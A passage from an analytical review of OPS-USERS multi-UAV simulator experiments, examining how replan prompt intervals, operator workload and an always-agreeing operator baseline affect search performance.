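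The apparent agreement between the two experiments would also be weaker evidence about prompts if each interval was paired with a particular map. If both experiments used the same hard map for the 30-second condition, the map could explain why operators found fewer targets in both. Comparing scores map by map would show whether it did, provided that each map had appeared with more than one starting interval.

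### Even workload, but no better performance

Workload was similar whichever prompt interval operators started with. Utilization varied little, and operators rated their workload at 2.83, 2.69 and 2.76 on a five-point scale after starting at 30, 45 and 120 seconds ($p = 0.931$). Their average confidence ratings were also close, at 3.00, 3.00 and 2.97. In the fixed-interval experiment, by contrast, more frequent prompts had made operators busier. Clare and colleagues conclude that being able to change the interval let operators regulate their own workload.

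That is plausible, particularly for the operators who raised the interval from a starting value of 30 seconds. But every operator in the experiment could set the interval, so the evidence comes from comparing it with an earlier experiment that had shorter missions and less practiced operators. Operators who knew the simulator better may have found it easier to ignore unwanted prompts, whether or not they could set the interval. The even workload may also follow directly from the even replanning rates, since replanning counts as busy time.

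Keeping workload down isn't always good for the mission. The 16 experienced operators were slightly busier than the others ($p = 0.061$) and their teams covered slightly more ground ($p = 0.052$), though both differences fell just short of significance. Clare and colleagues suggest that these operators may have spent more time guiding the search, which is one of the most useful things an operator can do. If an adjustable prompt interval reduced workload by discouraging this guidance, the reduction would not be worth the loss.

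The researchers report that letting operators set the prompt interval did not improve performance overall, and they note that choosing an interval may take attention away from the mission. They still recommend giving operators the choice, to avoid dangerously high workload. However, designers would have to choose the starting interval carefully, because operators never changed it in 38% of the missions.

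## Missions in which frequent replanners did better

In a third OPS-USERS experiment, operators replanned more often in the missions that covered the most ground than in those that covered the least. Some participants in this experiment could change what the planner tried to optimize. The result comes from Clare's doctoral thesis, which reanalyzed the missions to compare what the best and worst operators did.

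Thirty people each ran two 20-minute missions with ten hidden targets. A replan prompt appeared only when the planner found a plan it rated at least 5% better, so prompts depended on events in the mission rather than a timetable. Ten participants had a planner with a fixed objective. The other 20 could tell the planner to favor covering area, carrying out the operator's own tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets or saving fuel. Some could choose only one goal at a time, and the rest could choose any combination.

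Each participant had two missions. Headquarters kept its orders the same in one and changed them every five minutes in the other, for example from finding targets to destroying them.

### The best and worst missions

Clare used statistical clustering to divide the 60 missions into three groups by area covered, then compared the 11 missions in the top group with the 26 in the bottom group. The top group covered 76.6% of the area on average, compared with 61.7% for all 60 missions. Clare repeated the analysis with the missions grouped by targets found.

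| Operator's actions | Best and worst missions by area covered (11 and 26) | Best and worst missions by targets found (14 and 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of replans | More in the best, $F(1,35) = 10.485$, $p = 0.003$ | No significant difference, $p = 0.764$ |
| Time spent on each replan | Less in the best, $p = 0.022$ | No significant difference, $p = 0.541$ |
| Search tasks created | More in the best, $p < 0.001$ | No significant difference, $p = 0.504$ |
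| Likelihood of a "what if" query | No significant difference, $p = 0.062$ | No significant difference, $p = 0.791$ |
| Likelihood of changing the planner's objective | No significant difference, $p = 0.759$ | No significant difference, $p = 0.107$ |

In the missions that covered the most ground, operators created an average of 4.42 search tasks every two minutes, compared with 2.38 in the worst missions. They spent 4.5 seconds on each replan in the best missions, compared with 7.7 seconds in the worst. In a simulation that Clare fitted to the data, operators replanned 0.9 times per search task in the best missions and 1.2 times in the worst. Multiplying these rates by the number of search tasks gives a rough estimate of one replan every 30 seconds in the best missions and one every 42 seconds in the worst.

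On these estimates, the more frequent replanners spent about 18 seconds of every two minutes replanning, while the less frequent replanners spent about 22. The more frequent replanners may have been quicker with the display, which would have left them more time to study the map and think of places to search. If so, their frequent replanning could be a sign of skill rather than a cause of good performance.

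### How strong is this evidence?

Operators did not find significantly more targets in the missions that covered the most ground than in those that covered the least ($p = 0.587$). OPS-USERS counts each of the map's 4,150 cells as covered once any vehicle has passed through it. Rechecking a cell does not increase the area covered, even though a target may have moved there since. Operators who kept sending vehicles to new places could therefore raise the area covered without improving their chances of finding a moving target.

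Clare concentrated on area covered partly because it is a continuous measure and operators could see it on the map. But another reason was that the comparison by area had turned up differences in what operators did, while the comparison by targets found had not. The two analyses together tested ten differences in operators' actions. Multiplying the $p$-values by ten to allow for this leaves the differences in replans ($p = 0.03$) and search tasks ($p < 0.01$) significant, but not the difference in time per replan ($p = 0.22$).

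The tests also treat missions as independent, although each operator ran two. If a few unusually capable operators did well in both, the best group contains fewer than 11 different people. The comparison of time per replan covers only 29 of the 37 missions, presumably because some operators went two minutes or more without replanning, which left no replanning time to measure.

Operators could change the planner's objective, which makes the results harder to interpret. If an operator told the planner to prioritize area alone, the vehicles would ignore the operator's search tasks and stop actively tracking known targets. They would probably cover more ground, however often the operator replanned. Operators were about as likely to change the objective in the best missions as in the worst, but we can't infer from this which goals they chose.

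Operators also had to open the Schedule Comparison Tool to change the objective, which counts as a replan. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues found that operators who could choose several goals at once changed the objective less often than those limited to one. So the type of planner could have affected both the number of replans and the area covered.

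The orders from headquarters could also explain why frequent replanning and high coverage went together. Clare's master's thesis reports that operators performed better in missions with changing orders. In those missions, covering area to find new targets had the highest priority for the first five minutes, and each later change gave operators a reason to look for a new plan. If the best group contained more of these missions than the worst group, frequent replanning and high coverage would go together even if neither caused the other. Comparing missions with the same orders and the same type of planner would control for both factors, but the groups would be small.

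### Replans that carry new information

Even if the association is real, it may have more to do with search tasks than with replanning. The vehicles receive a new search task only after the operator replans, and OPS-USERS displays a notice encouraging the operator to replan whenever they create a search task. An operator with many ideas about where to search therefore has to replan often to act on them.

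An informative replan takes account of something new, such as a search task the operator has just created, a target they have just labelled or a change in their orders. A re-optimizing replan is a search for a better way to carry out the same goals with the same information about the mission. Two operators might each replan 20 times in ten minutes, but one opens the replanning tool after adding a search task or labelling a target, while the other opens it at every alert and usually finds the same tasks in a slightly more efficient arrangement. The first operator gives the vehicles much more new information to act on, even though both replan at the same rate.

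Re-optimizing can still be useful, for example if a vehicle has burned more fuel than expected and can no longer reach a high-priority target. But because the vehicles already redistribute approved tasks among themselves, asking the ground planner to improve an otherwise unchanged plan should help less, even though it takes the operator just as much time.

Clare's data fit this explanation reasonably well. Operators who created more search tasks also replanned more often (correlation 0.567), and their teams covered more ground (correlation 0.446). If replanning were linked to area covered only through search tasks, the correlation between the two should be roughly $0.567 \times 0.446 = 0.25$. A much higher correlation would suggest that replans also helped in some other way, or that replanning and area covered both reflected something else, such as skill.

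The estimated numbers of replans per search task are consistent with this. The best missions averaged 0.9 replans per search task, so every replan could have included a new search task. The worst missions averaged 1.2, so at least a sixth of their replans could not have included one. However, these averages come from a fitted simulation, and a replan without a new search task could still have included a newly labelled target.

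Search tasks only partly explain when people replanned. In Clare's simulation, operators replanned in proportion to the search tasks they created, and its predictions accounted for only about 4% of the variation in the average replanning rate over the course of a mission. Part of the error came from imperfect predictions of the search tasks, but operators probably had other reasons to replan too. Clare suggests that the best operators intervened more because they trusted the planner less.

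The mission records could provide a much better test. OPS-USERS logged the operators' actions, so researchers could label each replan by whether anything new had happened since the last accepted plan, then check which kind preceded gains in area covered or targets found. A new experiment could go further by giving every operator the same number of prompts, timed to follow new tasks for some and spaced evenly for others.

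### Why the earlier results may still hold

In another OPS-USERS experiment, by Clare and Cummings, 31 people each ran one mission with a prompt every 30 seconds and one with a prompt every 45 seconds. Compared with the adjustable-objective missions, these had twice as many targets, the vehicles traveled five times as fast, and operators received 71% more chat messages. Clare reports no significant difference in performance between the two intervals.

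| Experiment | When prompts appeared | Mission length | Main results for searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed intervals | Every 30, 45 or 120 s | 10 min | Consenters covered less ground and found fewer targets at 30 s than at 120 s |
| Adjustable interval | At an interval the operator could change, starting at 30, 45 or 120 s | 15 min | Fewest targets found after a 30 s start, with no significant difference in area covered |
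| Busier missions | Every 30 or 45 s | 10 min | No significant difference in performance |
| Adjustable objective | When a plan was at least 5% better | 20 min | More replans in the missions that covered the most ground, with no such link for targets found |

The experiments conflict only partly. Only the nine consenters in the fixed-interval experiment covered significantly less ground when prompted more often, and frequent replanning was linked to covering more ground only in the adjustable-objective missions. Operators found more targets with less frequent prompts in two experiments, but the number of targets found was not linked to replanning in the adjustable-objective missions.

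The first three experiments varied the prompts, while the cluster analysis compared people who had chosen to replan at different rates, so both results could be true. Similarly, the people in an office who send the most email may get the most done, even if more frequent email alerts would make everyone less productive.

A fixed timetable probably also leads to more re-optimizing replans. A prompt every 30 seconds sounds whether or not anything important has happened, so an operator who follows it will sometimes find little worth changing. With a 5% threshold, the planner has to find a worthwhile improvement before it prompts the operator. That improvement could still come from re-optimizing, but newly found targets and new search tasks probably produce many of the larger ones.

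Mission length could also matter. A vehicle may need several minutes to reach and search a distant area, so a search task created halfway through a mission has more time to produce results in a 20-minute mission than in a ten-minute one. Operators in the longer missions had more time to learn which plans were worth accepting. They were also less rushed, since the share of time they spent busy fell from about 60% at the start to 30% by the end.

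The simplest explanation may be that the experiments covered different ranges of replanning rates. Judging by Clare's figures, operators in the busier missions replanned about every 24 seconds when prompted every 30 seconds, and about every 27 seconds when prompted every 45. Even the more frequent replanners in the adjustable-objective missions probably replanned less often than this, about every 30 seconds. If performance improves with more frequent replanning up to some point and then declines, one experiment could capture the improvement and another the decline. But the difference between 24 and 30 seconds is small, and the 30-second figure is only an estimate, so this remains a possibility to test.

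### A test with 48 more operators

The gamers who did better when primed to trust the planner less took part in another of Clare's OPS-USERS experiments. Its 48 new participants first read favorable comments about the planner from earlier users, unfavorable comments, or none. Among the 18 who played video games at least weekly, those who read unfavorable comments replanned more often than those who read favorable ones ($p = 0.015$) and created more search tasks ($p = 0.036$). Their advantage was in area covered, 66.0% compared with 59.6%, but the difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.086$).

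This is better evidence than the cluster analysis that encouraging people to intervene can help, because Clare assigned the comments at random, which makes existing skill a less likely explanation. But the comparison included only five people who had read unfavorable comments and six who had read favorable ones, and Clare decided to examine gamers separately after the experiment. Among all 48 participants, the comments made no significant difference to area covered ($p = 0.984$). The gamers' extra replans also came with extra search tasks, so the experiment can't show which of the two improved the search.

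### Evidence beyond OPS-USERS

A brief search found no experiment from 2014 to 2026 that varied or measured how often one human operator replanned for several vehicles, but the search was too limited to rule out that such experiments exist. *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (2020), a review of research on underwater and aerial vehicles, found that work on mission planning mostly ignored the role and impact of human operators, which suggests that the wider field had paid little attention to such questions.

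The closest evidence from another simulator concerns manual steering rather than replanning. Gao, Cummings and Bertuccelli had pairs of operators supervise 24 simulated robots searching a building for victims in 25-minute trials. The robots followed an automated plan, but an operator could take over and steer one at a time. Clare grouped the trials by how often operators did this, and operators in the group with the least steering found significantly fewer victims than the rest. The group with the most steering did no better than the middle group, and its operators reported more time pressure. The benefit of steering therefore seems to level off. But steering a robot has an immediate effect, while replanning for a team may change nothing, so these results are little help in judging how often operators should replan.

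Shaikh and Goodrich (2018), in *When does a human replan?*, consider when to offer a new path to someone supervising a single robot. The user chooses a balance between going quickly, going stealthily and saving fuel, and the robot sets off across a map with moving enemies. Their design includes four occasions for replanning:

- a fixed time has passed;
- conditions have changed enough that the current path no longer matches the user's chosen balance;
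- the new path goes around an obstacle on a different side;
- the user decides to pause the robot and switch paths.

If a user has asked for stealth and an enemy approaches the path, for example, the second condition would trigger a prompt. The user would then learn of a change that affects their goal, whereas a prompt based on time alone might offer a path almost identical to the current one. Shaikh and Goodrich still planned to limit the more informative prompts to avoid irritating users. They had run simulations but not yet their planned user study, so they suggest when people might want to replan but have no data on when people actually do.

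A simulation without a human operator suggests that new information doesn't always justify a new plan. In *Maximizing Detection Probability in UAV Search Missions using Random-Key Optimizers* (2026), replanning after every observation produced 56 new plans but did no better than keeping a fixed plan. A moderate replanning rate worked best because it used new observations while leaving the optimizer enough time to improve each plan. Computing time is probably a smaller obstacle in OPS-USERS, where the algorithm plans in less than a second.

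## Operator overload as an explanation

In OPS-USERS, the operator's time is scarcer than the computer's. Each replan takes the operator away from other work for a few seconds. If a vehicle sends in a sensor image during that time, the new target stays unlabeled until the operator returns. If the armed UAV is following a hostile target, it can't fire until the operator approves the launch. One such delay hardly matters, but according to the overload explanation, frequent replanning adds so many that the operator can't keep up with the mission.

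Clare notes that a pop-up window or a sound alerts operators when they need to identify targets, approve launches or answer chat messages, and replan prompts also come with an alert. Operators decide for themselves when to create search tasks, so a busy operator would probably neglect search guidance first, long before missing a weapons approval.

### How busy replanning makes an operator

A simple formula gives the effect of replanning on utilization:

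$$U = U_0 + \frac{s}{T}$$

Here $U$ is utilization, $U_0$ is the share of the mission spent on other work, $s$ is the number of seconds the operator spends on each replan, and $T$ is the actual replan interval in seconds. Clare's model of OPS-USERS calculates workload essentially the same way.

If other work takes up 30% of the mission and each replan takes 12 seconds, an operator who replans every 30 seconds spends 40% of the mission replanning and is busy for 70% of it. The 12 seconds is illustrative; in Clare's adjustable-objective experiment, operators averaged 7.7 seconds per replan in the missions that covered the least ground and 4.5 seconds in those that covered the most.

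| Actual replan interval | Utilization at 12 s per replan (illustrative) | Utilization at 7.7 s per replan | Utilization at 4.5 s per replan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 70% | 56% | 45% |
| 45 s | 57% | 47% | 40% |
| 120 s | 40% | 36% | 34% |

The measured times make overload look much less likely. An operator who takes 7.7 seconds per replan and replans every 30 seconds spends about 26% of the mission replanning, so other work would have to fill another 44% to bring utilization to 70%. In Clare's data, target identification, weapons approvals and chat messages together took up about 30% of operators' time at the start and less later on, because most of the identifications and messages came early. Creating search tasks added to this. But these data came from 20-minute missions in a later experiment, and operators in the fixed-interval experiment may have been slower or had more to do.

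The formula also treats other work as fixed, but an operator may cut back on it to make time for replanning. An operator who spends an extra minute comparing schedules and a minute less creating search tasks is as busy as before, but the search may suffer.

### Where the 70% threshold comes from

Cummings and colleagues cite Schmidt (1978) and Cummings and Nehme (2010) for the claim that performance falls when operators are busy more than 70% of the time. Clare also cites Cummings and Guerlain (2007). These works support the claim in different ways.

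Schmidt studied air traffic control with a queueing model, in which tasks line up for a controller who handles them one at a time. Lee, Kolling and Lewis report in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization* that Schmidt found the average delay rose rapidly as the controller went from 65% to 75% busy.

A textbook queue behaves similarly. If tasks arrive at random, their lengths vary randomly (following an exponential distribution) and they take $m$ seconds on average, the average wait before the operator starts a task is:

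$$W = m\,\frac{U}{1-U}$$

For tasks that average 10 seconds, the wait is about 8 seconds at 44% utilization, 19 seconds at 65%, 30 seconds at 75% and 90 seconds at 90%. The wait grows faster as utilization rises, but it doesn't jump suddenly at 70%. The harm from a delay also depends on the task. A 20-second delay may make little difference to a chat message, but a moving target could leave sensor range in that time.

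Cummings and Guerlain had operators redirect cruise missiles in scenarios of varying difficulty, and found that performance dropped significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Clare cites a chapter by Cummings and Nehme on modeling the effects of workload for the point that operators who tried to bypass the planner could become so busy that their performance fell.

Clare's own model includes the 70% utilization threshold as an assumption. In the model, workload has little effect on the operator's contribution up to 70%, and then the contribution falls steeply, reaching zero at 100%. A drop in simulated performance above 70% therefore isn't independent evidence for the threshold.

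Lee and colleagues ran their own experiment and found that errors rose steadily as utilization increased. Twenty-eight participants set the speeds of incoming aircraft in a simplified air traffic control task, with breaks of 8 to 30 seconds between periods of continuous work. The chance of an error, based on a line fitted to the results, was about 30% at 44% utilization, 33% at 70% and 36% at 90%.

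However, they calculated utilization from the start of the latest break, so it rose the longer a person worked without another one. The extra errors may have come from going without a break rather than from having more to do per minute. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against a threshold in OPS-USERS, where operators alternate between short tasks and watching the map.

Lee and colleagues also object to relying on average utilization, because people can reach the same average in different ways. An operator who is busy for 70% of a 20-minute period might work for 14 minutes and then rest for six, or take many short breaks. In their experiment, the pattern of breaks made no significant difference to errors ($p = 0.853$), but no work period lasted longer than four minutes.

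### Waiting for attention

Tasks can wait because the operator is busy with something else or hasn't noticed them. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) measured both kinds of delay in MAUVE, an earlier MIT simulator. Twelve people each supervised four UAVs attacking air defenses in two 30-minute sessions. The UAVs started with complete plans, but unexpected events, such as new threats or system failures, could require the operator to change them. There were seven of these events in one session and 13 in the other.

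Waits caused by lost awareness of the situation averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waits in the queue and 82 seconds for waits while the operator worked out and sent a solution. Lost awareness accounted for 63% of all waiting in the sessions with seven events and 72% in those with 13.

Cummings and Mitchell counted a wait as lost awareness if a UAV needed attention while the operator was inactive. These waits were the largest source of delay and would make an operator look less busy, so low utilization doesn't prove that the operator is keeping up. Some inactive operators may also have been studying the map or thinking rather than losing track. Cummings and Mitchell also note that awareness can fall when people have too little to do, so it is difficult to blame every missed task on overload.

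These delays reduce the number of vehicles one person can supervise. A common estimate of that number, called fan-out, is:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1$$

*A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Crandall, Cummings and Nehme) defines neglect time as how long a vehicle can perform acceptably without attention, and interaction time as how long the operator needs to restore its performance. If a vehicle can manage alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, one person can supervise four such vehicles. If each vehicle also waits 10 seconds for the operator, the 20 seconds becomes 30 and the estimate falls to three.

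When Cummings and Mitchell included the wait times they measured, their estimates fell by 36–67%, depending on the type of decision support. These figures don't apply directly to OPS-USERS, where the vehicles divide the work among themselves and the operator doesn't attend to each one separately.

### The cost of switching back

A replan may also take up the operator's time after they close the Schedule Comparison Tool, because they have to work out what has changed on the map and remember what they were about to do. Cummings and Mitchell call this cognitive reorientation, but they could not measure it. Their software tracked the cursor, which could show when an operator was working on a particular UAV but not when the operator had regained a clear picture of its situation.

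Crandall and colleagues had a similar difficulty. Their measure of switching time combines the time an operator needs to get oriented and choose a vehicle with time spent simply monitoring. Separating the two would require knowing what the operator intended.

Uncounted reorientation time could bring the overload explanation closer to the measured times. If an operator spent 7.7 seconds comparing schedules and 4.3 seconds reorienting, each replan would take the full 12 seconds in the illustration. Utilization would include only the first 7.7 seconds, because watching the map doesn't count as busy time. At a 30-second interval, the operator would appear 56% busy but have only as much spare time as someone who was 70% busy. It is unknown whether reorientation takes close to four seconds in OPS-USERS.

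### Operators who tried to perfect the schedule

In MAUVE, some operators made their own overload worse. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, compared four types of decision support:

- a table of times and targets;
- a graphical timeline;
- a timeline that also highlighted future periods when several UAVs would need the operator at once, and recommended changes;
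- a timeline combined with automation that armed and fired weapons unless the operator objected.

Performance was lower in the sessions with 13 unexpected events ($p = 0.001$). In those sessions, the operators who received warnings and recommendations did significantly worse than the other three groups. They kept asking headquarters to delay strikes to remove conflicts from the whole schedule. Some of these conflicts were up to 15 minutes away and might never have occurred. Meanwhile, they neglected UAVs that needed immediate attention.

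Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee, in *The Impact of Intelligent Aiding for Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Schedule Management*, attribute this partly to a lack of stopping rules, the criteria people use to decide that a plan is good enough. Moving one strike could also create a new conflict elsewhere that the operator then had to fix.

Replan prompts in OPS-USERS could have a similar effect. Each one offers a supposedly better plan, and an operator who doesn't know how much improvement is worth a few seconds may feel obliged to look every time. But the average replan in Clare's data was short, so if operators had trouble stopping, they were probably opening the tool too often rather than spending minutes perfecting a single plan.

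The operators Cummings and Mitchell describe as cognitively saturated had trouble only in the sessions with 13 events, some of which came in groups of two or three within a minute. One coped by concentrating on two UAVs at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four, left one circling a target for nearly five minutes, and missed six. With only two cases, the first operator's better result may reflect skill rather than strategy. Still, the cases show that overload can appear in mission records as long lapses in some tasks while the operator works on others.

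Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee then tested a new display with 15 other people. One version showed how delaying a strike would affect a single UAV's schedule, and another showed the effects on all four. People performed best with the single-UAV version ($p = 0.004$), while those with the four-UAV version did no better than those without the new display. People with the four-UAV version also switched options on and off about twice as often, apparently because they had trouble seeing what each choice would change. Replanning time may therefore depend heavily on how much the operator has to compare, so a better display could make frequent replanning less demanding.

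The MAUVE results are weaker evidence than the number of papers suggests. The two papers by Cummings and Mitchell and the first experiment in the paper on intelligent aiding appear to describe the same 12 people, with only three assigned to each type of support. More replanning in MAUVE also meant more unexpected problems, whereas an OPS-USERS operator can ignore a prompt. The experiment shows that too much replanning work can overwhelm people, but not that prompts every 30 seconds create that much work.

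### Does overload fit the OPS-USERS results?

Consenters averaged 44% utilization. If performance falls only above 70%, overload is a poor explanation for their lower search scores at 30 seconds.

Consenters may have been busier at times than their average utilization suggests. If their utilization fell by 30 percentage points during a mission, as utilization did in Clare's longer missions, they would have been busy about 59% of the time at the start. That is still below the threshold, but they could have exceeded it briefly when several tasks arrived together.

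Utilization could also miss overload because it doesn't measure mental effort. Clare acknowledges that using it assumes every busy minute is equally demanding and monitoring takes no mental effort, and calls both assumptions dubious. Choosing where to search for a lost target may be much harder than answering a routine message, even if both take ten seconds.

But in the adjustable-interval experiment, operators found the fewest targets when the interval started at 30 seconds, and they rated their workload about the same then as with the other starting intervals. Workload ratings can reflect mental effort, so substantial overload should probably have raised them.

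Performance in the busier missions did not differ significantly between the two prompt intervals, but this is not a strong test of the overload explanation. Overload seems more likely to appear in these missions, because operators had less time to spare, but the two prompt intervals led to actual replan intervals only about three seconds apart. Even at 7.7 seconds per replan, that difference would change utilization by less than four percentage points.

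Replanning more often does not necessarily make operators much busier. In the best-performing of Clare's missions with adjustable objectives, operators replanned often but quickly, and their utilization was not significantly higher than that of operators in the worst-performing ones ($p = 0.125$).

Overload is more plausible for the operators who replanned rapidly on their own, because their workload did rise. Someone who replanned every 15 seconds and took 7.7 seconds each time would spend about half the mission in the comparison tool. If other work took up another 30%, utilization would be 81%.

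For consenters, a milder explanation than overload fits better, which is that replanning took time away from guiding the search. At 7.7 seconds each, the 15 or so extra replans at the 30-second interval would take nearly two minutes. If consenters made up this time by creating fewer search tasks, the search could suffer without utilization rising. They could still have approved weapons launches promptly, which would fit the lack of a significant difference in hostile targets destroyed.

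Researchers could test this explanation with the existing records by counting the search tasks each consenter created at 30 and 120 seconds, allowing for differences between maps. If the counts were the same, having less time to guide the search would be a less convincing explanation, though the operators might still have chosen worse places to search.

Reply times to chat messages could help detect overload that doesn't show up in utilization. The MAUVE researchers included a chat box partly for this purpose, since people with less attention to spare should take longer to answer. If consenters in OPS-USERS replied more slowly at the 30-second interval, that would suggest they were under more strain, even though they didn't spend significantly more time on measured tasks.

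### Is a moderate replanning rate best?

If replanning too often overloads operators and replanning too rarely leaves vehicles with outdated plans, performance should be highest somewhere in between. Clare relates the effects of workload to the Yerkes–Dodson law, according to which performance rises with workload up to a point and then declines, forming an inverted U. Clare also cites a 1978 survey by Miller that found the same pattern between the rate at which people receive information and their ability to respond correctly.

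The Yerkes-Dodson law comes from a 1908 experiment that tested how quickly mice learned when they received electric shocks of different strengths. Later researchers extended it to stress and workload in people, so the law's name alone is little reason to expect a particular curve relating replanning frequency to performance.

An inverted U could also arise without an effect of stress. If an operator replans at regular intervals and new tasks appear at random, a task waits an average of 15 seconds for the next replan when the interval is 30 seconds, and 60 seconds when it is 120 seconds. Replanning more often reduces this wait but takes more of the operator's time. An intermediate rate could be best because it balances waiting time against operator time, even if the operator never feels overworked.

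System dynamics modelers, who simulate feedback in complex systems, generally avoid building a U-shaped relationship into a model because it suggests more than one cause. Clare's model therefore represents the benefits of intervening and the harm from overload separately.

The OPS-USERS experiments provide little evidence of an inverted U for replanning. An inverted U would require lower scores at both ends, but consenters' search scores were lower only at 30 seconds and did not drop significantly at 120. In the adjustable-interval experiment, operators destroyed the most hostile targets when they started at 45 seconds, but differences between the maps could explain this. The Yerkes–Dodson law also concerns workload, and consenters' utilization did not differ significantly between intervals, so their results may cover only a small part of any workload curve.

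Three intervals are too few to establish the shape of the curve. A parabola can fit any three average scores exactly, which leaves no other result to check it against. Even if the interval made no difference, the middle one would score best about a third of the time by chance.

Averaging across people can also hide the interval at which each person does best. If one operator does best when replanning every 25 seconds and another when replanning every 90, their combined scores may look almost flat even though each has a clear peak. A better experiment would test the same people at five or more intervals, perhaps from 15 to 240 seconds, and record how often they actually replanned. It would still give only the best average rate for a mission, and Cummings and colleagues suspect that the best interval changes during the mission.

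## How the planner performs when the operator always agrees

To separate the planner's effect from the operator's, Cummings and colleagues removed almost all of the operator's decisions in a second part of the fixed-interval experiment. One person ran 27 more missions, nine at each prompt interval, as a "perfectly obedient" operator. This person opened the Schedule Comparison Tool at every prompt, accepted the proposed plan unchanged, and never created a search task. Accepting a plan usually took less than half a second, so even 20 replans would take only about ten seconds of a ten-minute mission. The team still needed a person to label targets and approve missile launches.

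The researchers compared these missions with those of the nine consenters, who had followed the prompts reliably but changed about 30% of the proposed plans. With the obedient operator, the area covered rose steadily as the prompt interval lengthened. The consenters covered up to 30% more ground at 30 and 45 seconds ($p < 0.001$ for both), but not significantly more at 120 seconds ($p = 0.411$). The consenters also found 20% to 50% more targets at every interval.

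| Score | Consenters compared with the obedient operator | Did the difference depend on the interval? |
|---|---|---|
| Area covered | Higher, $F(1,24) = 13.3$, $p < 0.001$ | Not significantly, $p = 0.501$ |
| Targets found | Higher, $F(1,24) = 17.8$, $p < 0.001$ | Not significantly, $p = 0.179$ |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference, $F(1,24) = 0.001$, $p = 0.974$ | Not significantly, $p = 0.675$ |

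The team whose operator always agreed covered less ground at short replanning intervals. Overload can't easily explain this, because the operator spent almost no time on replanning and had nothing to decide. Consenters also searched less well at 30-second intervals than at 120-second intervals, and at least part of that loss could have come from the vehicles' behavior rather than the operators'.

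The statistical evidence for this is limited, though. The overall tests, which combined both kinds of operator, showed no significant effect of the interval on either search score. Cummings and colleagues describe the obedient operator's improvement as linear but don't test it separately. The gap in area between the consenters and the obedient operator was significant at 45 seconds but not at 120, and they write that it had closed. That difference in significance doesn't establish that the gap shrank, and a direct test of whether it did gave $p = 0.501$.

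### More spare time for searching

Cummings and colleagues think the obedient operator's team probably covered more ground at longer replanning intervals because the vehicles had more spare time. The vehicles don't get new tracking and strike tasks until the operator accepts the next plan, so a longer interval gives them more time to search.

It is easy to calculate how long a task waits if the operator accepts a plan every $T$ seconds. A task that arises $t$ seconds after the last plan waits $T - t$ seconds for the next one. If it is equally likely to arise at any moment, the average wait is:

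$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T (T-t)\,dt = \frac{T}{2}$$

A task that arises at a random time waits, on average, half the replanning interval before the next replan, which is 15, 22.5 or 60 seconds for intervals of 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Lengthening the interval from 30 to 120 seconds could therefore leave one vehicle free to search for an extra 45 seconds per new task. If eight new tasks arise in a ten-minute mission with four vehicles, the team gains six vehicle-minutes of searching, or 15% of its 40 vehicle-minutes.

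The actual gain per task would often be smaller. A vehicle may have other approved tasks to do, and a tracking task that isn't due for two minutes loses nothing by waiting one minute. But a single target can create several tasks, because the operator must approve a new tracking task after each visit to the target, according to Southern's MIT master's thesis, *Human-Guided Management of Collaborating Unmanned Vehicles in Degraded Communication Environments* (2010), which used the same simulator.

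Short missions exaggerate the effect. With prompts every 120 seconds, the last useful plan in a ten-minute mission comes at eight minutes, so tasks that arise in the final fifth of the mission are never sent to the vehicles. With prompts every 30 seconds, only tasks from the last 30 seconds are missed.

The vehicles thus search more partly because they delay other work. In the extreme case, an operator who approved only the first plan would leave the vehicles plenty of time to search, but they would never attack any hostile target they found. A higher score for area covered is therefore a poor reason to lengthen the replanning interval if the other scores fall.

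The number of hostile targets destroyed held up at longer replanning intervals, which is slightly puzzling if strike tasks waited four times as long at 120 seconds as at 30. Cummings and colleagues write that the armed UAV followed a target as soon as the operator labelled it hostile, which suggests little or no wait. Southern, however, writes that the operator first had to approve a new schedule containing the strike task. A one-minute wait may rarely have caused the team to miss a target. Longer intervals may also have helped the team find more hostile targets, making up for the later strikes. The delay is consistent with Maere and colleagues' finding that more replanning went with more targets destroyed.

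The spare-time explanation could also account for why consenters seemed to gain little from intervals longer than 45 seconds. Their search tasks also had to wait for the next accepted plan. A longer interval would have given the vehicles more time to search but delayed the consenters' instructions about where to look, and the two effects could have roughly cancelled out. The obedient operator created no search tasks, so a longer interval gave the vehicles more search time without delaying any instructions. For participants who replanned between prompts, as they generally did in the 120-second missions, the average wait would have been shorter than $T/2$.

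Churn could also have reduced the area covered at the 30-second interval, because the obedient operator sent the vehicles a new task list at every prompt. A simple test of the spare-time explanation would be to have the vehicles loiter in their spare time. If the explanation is right, longer intervals should no longer increase the area covered.

### How much does the comparison show?

One person ran all the obedient missions, but this operator made few decisions, so another person following the same instructions would probably have obtained similar scores, apart from differences in how quickly they labelled targets. By the later missions, the obedient operator also had far more practice than any consenter, so inexperience is unlikely to explain why the obedient operator found fewer targets.

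The choice of consenters matters more, because they had outperformed the other 22 participants. The gains of up to 30% more area and 50% more targets therefore came from some of the best operators, and a typical operator might add much less to the planner.

Clare later made a less selective comparison, using one 20-minute obedient mission under the conditions of the adjustable-objective experiment.

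| Missions | Area covered | Gain over the obedient mission |
|---|---|---|
| One obedient mission | 56.2% | |
| Average of all 60 missions in the adjustable-objective experiment | 61.7% | 10% |
| Average of the best group in that experiment | 76.6% | 36% |
| Average of 96 missions by 48 later operators | 63.0% | 12% |

On these figures, an ordinary operator increases the area covered by about a tenth. But 16 of the 96 later missions (17%) covered less area than the mission in which the operator accepted every plan and created no search tasks, so the operators in those 16 missions might have done better to do the same.

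However, Clare's comparison included only one obedient mission, which is an unreliable baseline. In Southern's simulated ten-minute missions, the area covered had a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. If obedient missions vary that much, another run could easily have covered 50% or 65% of the map, and at 65% it would have beaten the average operator. A single mission also can't show whether an obedient operator does better with less frequent replanning.

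### Simulated operators and delayed messages

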